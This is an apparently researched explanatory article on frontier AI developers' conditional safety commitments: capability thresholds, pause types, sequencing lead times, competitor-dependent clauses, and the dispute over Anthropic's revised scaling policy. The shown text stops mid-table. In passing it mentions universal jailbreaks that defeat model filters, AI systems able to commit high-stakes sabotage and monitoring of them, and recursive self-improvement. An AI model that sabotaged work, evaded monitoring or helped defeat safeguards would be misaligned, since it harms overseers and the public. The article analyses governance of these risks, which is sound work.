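# When AI developers' safety commitments depend on outside conditions: thresholds, pauses and the order of steps

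## What is a staged safety commitment, and what is the sequencing problem?

A staged safety commitment is an AI company's promise to put a protective measure in place before it trains, uses or releases a more dangerous model. These promises come from frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Several companies began publishing such promises in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later counted twelve companies with a published policy.

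The policies go by different names, but most use if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development if it doesn't. (Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea, and he is married to Anthropic's president.) Much of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can support the same text. The first group expects it to lead to safeguards, and the second expects it to require little more than tests.

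Many of these promises now also depend on events outside the company, such as what a rival does or whether a law passes. This makes the order of the steps much harder to settle than in the simple form.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

The usual example is a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and even fewer also want to. A model that could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of work in progress, would give that expertise to anyone with access to the model.

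A developer must first say how much help from a model is too much, and that level is the capability threshold. Karnofsky sets it at the point where the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes this person has no deep experience in the field, probably a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The threshold depends on who is being helped, since a model that falls well short of it for this person could already be a serious help to a trained biologist. METR's template for company policies covers both the non-expert and the expert who seeks a weapon of the worst kind.

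Developers could instead use computing power or an estimate of overall risk as the trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability tracks the hazard more directly than computing power and is currently easier to measure than risk. But a measure of capability can miss how people will use a system after release.

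The next step is to test the model. Ideally, researchers would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group only the equipment, and count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would involve making and releasing the weapon. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless stand-in, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat and record where the advice helps most. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were far simpler, such as sets of questions on chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than advising on the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score shows little about whether the model could help with that task. A model may also score too low because the testers prompted it badly, or too high because its training data included similar questions. Some policies therefore include a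 buffer, so that developers act on warning signs below the threshold.

Karnofsky's example requires two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives much the same example and adds real-time monitoring.

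The last part is what the developer does if the safeguards are not ready. In Karnofsky's version, the developer does not release or even store such a model, which probably means halting development once the warning signs appear. Published policies are least firm on this part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of them describe a pause in discretionary terms such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company with such a policy may still run every test, but an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its commitment.

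### Stopping training, internal use or release

People in this debate use "pause" to mean different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, which StanislavKrym (2026) described as a pause in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The two statements are consistent because Amodei was rejecting a halt to the whole field, while the post's title described one run at one company. The word "pause" is therefore of little use without naming the activity that stops, and there are three main candidates.

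When a developer stops training, the new model does not yet exist. Anthropic's delay was of this kind, moving the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that the company will extend the delay if safety progress falls short. Smaller research runs continued in the meantime, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

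A stop to internal use bars a company's staff from using an existing model for a stated purpose. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a 14-day wait at Anthropic after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

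A stop to release keeps a model from customers, but the company may go on using it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's announcements, mentions a hold on general release of some newer models until the company's misuse filters improve.

Where a developer needs to stop depends on the danger. Withholding release keeps novices from using the model for weapons advice, but the weights already exist and a thief could take them. Only stopping training avoids that. Withholding release also doesn't prevent recursive self-improvement, since an unreleased model can still help build the next one. OpenAI's policy, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, made a similar distinction. If a model still had a "high" risk score after safeguards, OpenAI could develop it further but not release it. If the score was still "critical", OpenAI could not develop it further either.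 Amodei's proposal for legislation would have companies assess risk before training, before internal use and before release.

### Internal and external conditions

An internal condition is one that a developer can meet through its own work, such as finishing a filter, hardening its servers, or hiring people to run the tests. An external condition depends on others, and five kinds come up repeatedly.

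The most common outside condition in company policies is competitors' conduct. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a developer loosen its promise if someone who had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. Some policies take competitors into account by considering marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other models and tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, for example, that Google DeepMind assesses capability levels relative to "widely available" models, that Meta's threshold applies only where a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and that Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Anthropic's 2026 policy depends even more on what competitors do.

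Verification is a separate condition, because a rival's promise is little use to a company that cannot check whether the rival is keeping it. Tech Trenches criticizes Anthropic's training delay on these grounds, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins.

Law matters because voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them. Karnofsky did not expect such promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run.

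The state of safety research is partly an internal condition and partly an external one, because a company can fund research but can't control when it succeeds. For example, getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open problem in 2024, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee of a solution within any particular time. A promise to wait for a solution therefore depends partly on progress across the whole field.

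Society's defences are the condition furthest from a developer's control. Karnofsky points out that strict limits on access to key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make some weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. The same model would then be less dangerous, but its test score would not change, so a capability threshold alone would not reflect the difference.

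An external condition can switch a duty on, as when a developer says it will slow down if others do, or switch a duty off, as when it says it will keep its safeguards unless others race ahead. Until the condition is met, only the second kind of commitment binds the developer.

### The sequencing problem

The sequencing problem is the difficulty of ordering steps when each party, or each step, waits for another. It arises within a company, between companies, and between levels of government.

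Within a single company, the sequencing problem is that a dangerous capability may arrive before its safeguard is ready. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, the company would then put further work on hold or take other precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes six months to build. To avoid a halt, the company has to start work on the safeguard six months, or one and a half doublings, before the model reaches the dangerous level. At that point the model's ability is 2^(−6/4), or about 35%, of the dangerous level. More generally, with a doubling time D and a building time L, work has to start when the ability is at 2^(−L/D) of the dangerous level.

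| Doubling time | Time to build the safeguard | Work must start at | Halt needed if work starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 35% of the dangerous level | 2 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 12.5% | 4 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | 35% | 1 month |

If the doubling time halves, work must start at 12.5%, when the model is still three doublings short of the threshold and the danger looks remote. A company that also builds its safeguards twice as fast can again start at 35%, because the starting point depends only on the ratio of L to the doubling time. If the company needs two months to run and interpret its tests before it begins to build, L in the first case becomes eight months and the starting point falls to 25%.

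The assumed pace is plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, of June 2026, reports that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. The halving is plausible too. According to WPXI, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But length of task is a different quantity from skill at advising a weapon-maker, and nobody has a scale for measuring whether a model is 35% of the way to guiding a novice. Ability may also jump with each new model instead of rising smoothly, so a developer could go from well below the starting point to above the threshold in a single training run. The calculation is therefore a fair guide to how lead times behave, but it can't reliably predict actual dates.

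A pause adds the missing months directly, while pacing lengthens the doubling time. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes pacing as intentionally slowing AI development.

Between companies, the problem is that each may wait for the others. If two developers each promise to slow down if the other does, both can keep the promise while neither slows. Tech Trenches attacked an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, as one "that never has to be kept". But a company that goes first can fall behind. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 and, Business Standard reports, said the pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, credits competition with driving progress and giving people choice. It also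 asks for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose ground to those that don't.

One way to address this problem is to decide in advance who moves first. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work, and that other developers should be told and then pause too. This settles who starts, but that developer still has to believe the others will follow. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that developers or countries that rush ahead may each prefer to go slowly if the others do, in which case the obstacle is what they expect of one another.

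The third form of the problem involves company practice, national law and international agreement. In the path Karnofsky described in 2024, companies try out voluntary commitments, formal standards and outside audits follow, and policymakers then write regulations based on what has proved practical. Lawmakers on that path wait for companies, but companies have reasons to wait for lawmakers, since a law would bind their rivals too. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. Countries face the same difficulty with each other. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about regulation within a country, relative to the alternatives, but observes that it will only go so far if some other country is less restrained, and that the threat of foreign competition weakens the case for it at home. No international body has the authority over states that a government has over companies,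 so an agreement between countries needs governments that are already willing to restrain their own developers.

The levels also move at different speeds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard. His three-step plan from autumn 2026 starts with a step a company can take alone, giving outside evaluators employee-like access. In the second step, democratic governments and industry work together on the pace of AI, and in the third, the United States and China coordinate. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought the practices might be mature enough for policymakers to begin writing regulations in as little as two years or so. Two years and two months later, Amodei's proposal for legislation was still, in his words, "an early outline".

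## How did company policies come to depend on what competitors do?

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, took account of other developers only in extreme emergencies. By 2026, Anthropic firmly promised to delay a model only if the company was clearly ahead of its competitors or if all relevant competitors had strong safety measures. Between those years, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each made their safeguards depend in some way on other developers.

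### The 2023 promise and its exception

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at ASL-3 and would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic's models reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or delay release until they were.

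Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had one exception that depended on other developers' behaviour. The company said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would publish its case as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have counted as such an emergency.

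### A wider exception in 2024

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had no exception for what competitors did. The sixteen signatories, which included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could count only its model's marginal risk, meaning the risk the model added to what already existed. A rival's release would then change what the company had to do, even without an explicit exception.

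Anthropic widened its own exception five months later, in version 2.0 of the RSP. Under a footnote in the policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still said that it maintained its "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept risks acceptable.

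This condition was much easier to meet than the one from 2023. It covered any frontier developer and no longer required an imminent catastrophe or prior consultation with governments. The footnote also had no provision for restoring the safeguards if the other developer later improved.

The same update made the thresholds less precise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the main changes in its changelog, which covers every version. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It doubled the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to frequent testing at the expense of quality. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer because evaluation science was not advanced enough to justify a precise figure. These were reasonable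 responses to practical problems, and none concerned competitors, but they made it harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic had crossed a threshold.

### The promise to define the next safety level

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it would always know where the next threshold was before it got close.

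Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) dropped this promise on 31 March. Anthropic explained in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and that it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Critics pointed out that under the original promise Anthropic should have defined ASL-4 by then, and accused it of retreating quietly.

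The accusation of secrecy is weak for the March 2025 change, because Anthropic recorded it publicly seven weeks before the release. The complaint about substance is stronger. A promise to define the next level first matters most when a company is about to move up a level, and Anthropic withdrew the promise just before it did so. Version 2.1 partly made up for this by setting some higher thresholds. It added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it split the threshold for automated AI research into two. But the original promise had covered the tests as well as the thresholds.

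Anthropic made another late change in version 2.2, eight days before the release. ASL-3 security had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to withstand. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak (a prompt technique that defeats all of a model's protections) than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument may be correct, but this was the second time in two months that Anthropic had relaxed a requirement shortly before having to meet it.

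### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other companies also wrote competitors into their policies in 2025, a year before Anthropic's larger change.

OpenAI set the most conditions. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system that reaches either of the framework's two levels of concern, "High" or "Critical" capability, without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The minimum level of protection therefore depends on the other developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remain more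 protective with very few of its own, and the main protection would then be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

Google DeepMind's clause is broader and vaguer. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would do little for society unless all the relevant developers provided similar protection. The company's own adoption of the framework's protocols may therefore depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The company can loosen a safeguard without waiting for any particular event, and it doesn't have to announce that it has relied on the clause. The framework does include a general aim of telling governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk.

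Meta's threshold depends on what other developers' models can do. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of its listed catastrophes if it could not reduce the risk. As other developers release capable models, fewer of Meta's models can meet that condition. The requirement then weakens without Meta making a decision it could announce. It is also hard to see how the requirement would ever tighten, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

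xAI's framework of August 2025 works differently, since its main test for misuse is a number that the company can check by itself. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. That is an internal condition, and a rival's release doesn't alter the result.

| Policy | What can loosen the safeguards | What the company must disclose | What tightens them again |
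|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The overall level of AI risk, including from its own models | No provision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | The adjustment, and support for the claim that OpenAI remains more protective | No provision, beyond staying above the other developer |
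| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific to the clause | Wider adoption would remove the reason for loosening |
| Meta, February 2025 | The same dangerous help is available elsewhere | Nothing specific to the clause | No provision |

A weakness of all these clauses is that they cover when a company may relax its safeguards in much more detail than when it must strengthen them. If several companies loosened their safeguards in response to one careless developer, and that developer then reformed, most of the clauses would not require the companies to restore their safeguards. This weakness doesn't settle whether the underlying argument about marginal risk is sound.

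### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic completely rewrote the RSP on 24 February 2026. It introduced the new version as a response to what it had learned over two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy itself, the company gave a more specific reason, which it called a collective action problem. It argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on all developers, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

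The company also wrote that its previous policy had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is not quite accurate, given the 2024 footnote, but the older policy did require safeguards unless Anthropic invoked an exception. Version 3.0 reversed this default for the most demanding safeguards, which Anthropic now has to meet only if certain facts about its competitors hold.

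Anthropic's policy centers on a table with two columns of safeguards for each capability threshold. One column lists the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what others do. The other lists its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two columns differ more at some thresholds than at others.

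| Capability threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Does it expect to meet the industry recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, for people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Yes, continuously, but without a guarantee |
| Significant help with novel weapons, for groups such as expert-backed teams | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | It states no expectation |
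| AI systems with the access and ability to commit high-stakes sabotage | Report on their capabilities, on monitoring and on the level of risk | Yes, continually, but without a guarantee |
| AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates research in key fields | Security research, comprehensive logging, alignment assessments, better internal testing and externally reviewed reports | It expects to lead the industry, but makes no guarantee of safety |

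The last row is the clearest example of this separation. The industry recommendation calls for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models do not have dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plan is to "resource and complete" ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and study its models' tendencies. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the recommended argument, because its plan does not commit it to achieving that result.

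Even Anthropic's recommendations depend partly on competitors. Anthropic would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. A company inside such a regime would not have to guard its weights against the other members. A joint agreement would therefore make security less expensive for each member, while a developer acting alone would have to meet the highest standard.

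Version 3.0 also introduced two documents to make up for the loss of firm promises. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals, "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress publicly. It may change the goals, but it will try not to make one easier simply because it could not achieve it.

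For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws.) It had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties that ran from April to September. The result is specific and useful, and it came early, although Anthropic both set the goal and graded it.

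The second document is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. Anthropic must describe its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also say so when it considers its models dangerous in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models.

If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk, the report must also compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must describe the benefits of continuing and list what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about adding little risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints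 some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

These are the most detailed disclosure rules attached to any of the clauses described here. They make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse, because it would have to publish the comparison and defend it, but they do not stop it from going ahead once it has done so.

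### The commitments in Appendix A

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix covers three scenarios, and the first two concern "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could dramatically accelerate top research teams, which in practice meant compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. A model that only crossed a biological weapons threshold would not trigger the promises in those two scenarios.

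The first scenario is "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

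In the second, "Competitors have strong safety measures", Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay until it does.

The third scenario, "General upleveling", applies when a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but will "not necessarily" delay.

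If Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model and two rivals are close behind, its obligations depend on what it knows about them.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Promise to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that neither will soon have a comparable model | Yes, until it can show that the risk is contained or its lead ends |
| Strong evidence that both are close and both have contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards match theirs |
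| One is close and has contained the risk, the other is close and has not | None |
| Both are close, and it can't tell how safe they are | None that clearly applies, so Anthropic uses its judgement |

The third row describes the race that worries most supporters of these policies, yet Appendix A requires nothing in that case. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning, since pausing alone would leave the careless rival ahead. But it also means that one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, however many careful ones there are. The fourth row may be the most common, because companies keep their safeguards and unreleased models confidential. Anthropic wrote that it would often lack the information to determine which scenario applied.

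Unlike the 2024 footnote, Appendix A has provisions that can tighten Anthropic's commitments. The promise to delay takes effect when Anthropic gains a clear lead or when its competitors become safe. The third scenario lets a single company raise Anthropic's standards by showing that a better safeguard is practical. But Appendix A lacks the default rule to which the footnote was an exception.

### Later versions and a moving threshold

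Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, clarified that the company may also pause in cases outside Appendix A. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases to improve the safety of its models. This corrects any reading of version 3.0 as ruling out a solo pause, but it does not oblige Anthropic to pause, because the company could strongly consider pausing and decide against it.

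Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3, of 26 May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds) whom the team would have to recruit if the best AI models were still those of 2023. Other companies' releases don't affect this fixed baseline, whereas under Meta's test a rival's release can make a model count as less dangerous.

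The threshold for automated AI research changed twice. These changes directly affect competitors' role because a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under Appendix A. Under version 3.1 and later, the threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

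"Doubling" here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy compared the actual pace of progress with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, of 8 July, added a second comparison, with the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose, for illustration, that progress used to be ninefold a year and is still ninefold with AI's help, but would have slowed to threefold without it because computing power had become scarce. Under version 3.1, the threshold would be double the threefold pace, which means two years' progress in one, or 3 × 3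 = 9, and Anthropic would have reached it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would also have to double the old ninefold pace, which means an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9).

Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace might continue without accelerating. It also tightened a second requirement, from a trend that "could lead" to greater acceleration to one that "seems likely to lead" to it. Both changes are defensible, but they made the threshold harder to cross and so postponed everything that depends on it, including the promises in Appendix A and the mandatory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports.

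Version 3.4 also loosened one internal check. Fully unredacted Risk Reports must now go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Version 3.0 had relied partly on the staff who received the full reports to raise concerns if the public version left out too much.

Within months, there was disagreement over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI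 in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes her view that "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have happened already.

On 10 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in its stock market listing papers that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three successive versions of the filing. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". On 9 November, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing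 concerns the direction of the company's research.

The consequences for Appendix A are less clear. The first scenario covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a finding about future models could be enough to make it apply. But Anthropic did not indicate in the filing which future models it meant or when it expected them. The duty to delay would also require clear evidence that no competitor was close, and a lead is hard to measure. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A few days earlier, its co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

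### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic since writing his 2024 essay on if-then commitments, was the most prominent defender of version 3.0. He argued that a commitment is a good way to force work to happen when the company can meet it with effort. The ASL-3 requirements had been of this kind and had pushed Anthropic to build much better defences against jailbreaks. He thought the requirements for later levels had created the wrong incentives. This is plausible, because a company that can't meet a requirement without giving up more than it is willing to has a strong reason to decide that its model has not quite reached the threshold, or that a weaker safeguard will do. Setting a public goal, which the company might openly miss, could then produce more safety than keeping a rule that it would quietly bend.

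GovAI reached a similar view, with more reservations. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It also valued the new Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. The competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta cannot be evidence of this, because they predate the change. If anything, Anthropic was moving towards a position that Google DeepMind had taken a year earlier.

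Mowshowitz objected to the breach of trust. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep the promise, rather than ignoring it once it became inconvenient. But he held that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it would make future coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. The objection is especially strong here because Appendix A depends on trust between developers. Anthropic wants competitors to make their safety visible so that it can respond in kind, and they have to believe that it will still keep its own promises when they do.

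Much of the argument on forums was about what Anthropic had originally promised. Defenders can point out that the company always called the RSP a living document, set out a procedure for changing it, and followed that procedure, publishing the text and a changelog. Nobody who read the whole policy could have thought it was permanent. Critics can reply that people at Anthropic had presented it differently. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published an Alignment Forum post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*, and a year later the company still described its refusal to train or deploy without safeguards as its core commitment. A reader could reasonably have expected the details to change but the promise to stop to remain.

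The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic kept its promise about how it would change the policy, but it gave up the commitment that had made the policy worth citing as an alternative to a general pause. It did so before the commitment had required it to give up much, so there was no open violation. The timing still mattered because the old policy had, since March 2025, treated a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a threshold with its own required safeguards. If that policy had still been in force in November 2026, and Anthropic had reached the conclusion it announced that month under the policy's somewhat different definition, it would have needed to have those safeguards or stop, unless it invoked the footnote. Under version 3.4, it has plans to carry out and must delay only if its competitors are far enough behind or safe enough.

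The dispute continued into that autumn. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3 among his reasons to doubt the company, because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give adequate assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on the internal use of models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports Amodei's reply, which listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, including a delay to the Mythos model, very aggressive filtering of biological content, and support for California's AI safety law and for export controls. Mowshowitz accepted that these were substantial sacrifices, although he thought other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The reply is fair evidence of what Anthropic has been willing to do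 so far, but it doesn't resolve Calvin's complaint, which was about what the company is bound to do.

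## Should a developer slow down alone, or only if others do?

Anthropic defended its 2026 policy partly by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. That can happen, but only if the pause makes some other developer considerably more dangerous. The risk is smallest when the developer is far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken. Once that lead is gone, developers need a way to slow down together, and an agreement to do so may be illegal in the United States.

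### When a lone pause backfires

In its June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic argues that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". These claims differ, because a pause that only changes the front-runner achieves little but does no harm unless the new front-runner takes bigger risks than it would have in second place.

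Suppose two developers, a leader and a rival, are each about to release a model. The leader's model has a 4% risk of causing a catastrophe if it is released now, and 1% if the leader pauses to finish its safeguards. The rival's model has a 5% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that neither model causes a catastrophe is 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912 without the pause, so the total risk is 8.8%. With the pause, the chance is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, and the total risk is about 6%.

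The pause backfires if it raises the rival's risk, r, enough to outweigh this gain. The break-even point is where 0.99 × (1 − r) = 0.912, so r is about 7.9%. To reach that point, the rival's risk would have to rise by more than half because the leader waited.

The result depends on how many rivals there are and on whether the risks are really independent.

| Situation | Total risk without the pause | Total risk with the pause | The pause backfires if it raises each rival's risk above |
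|---|---|---|---|
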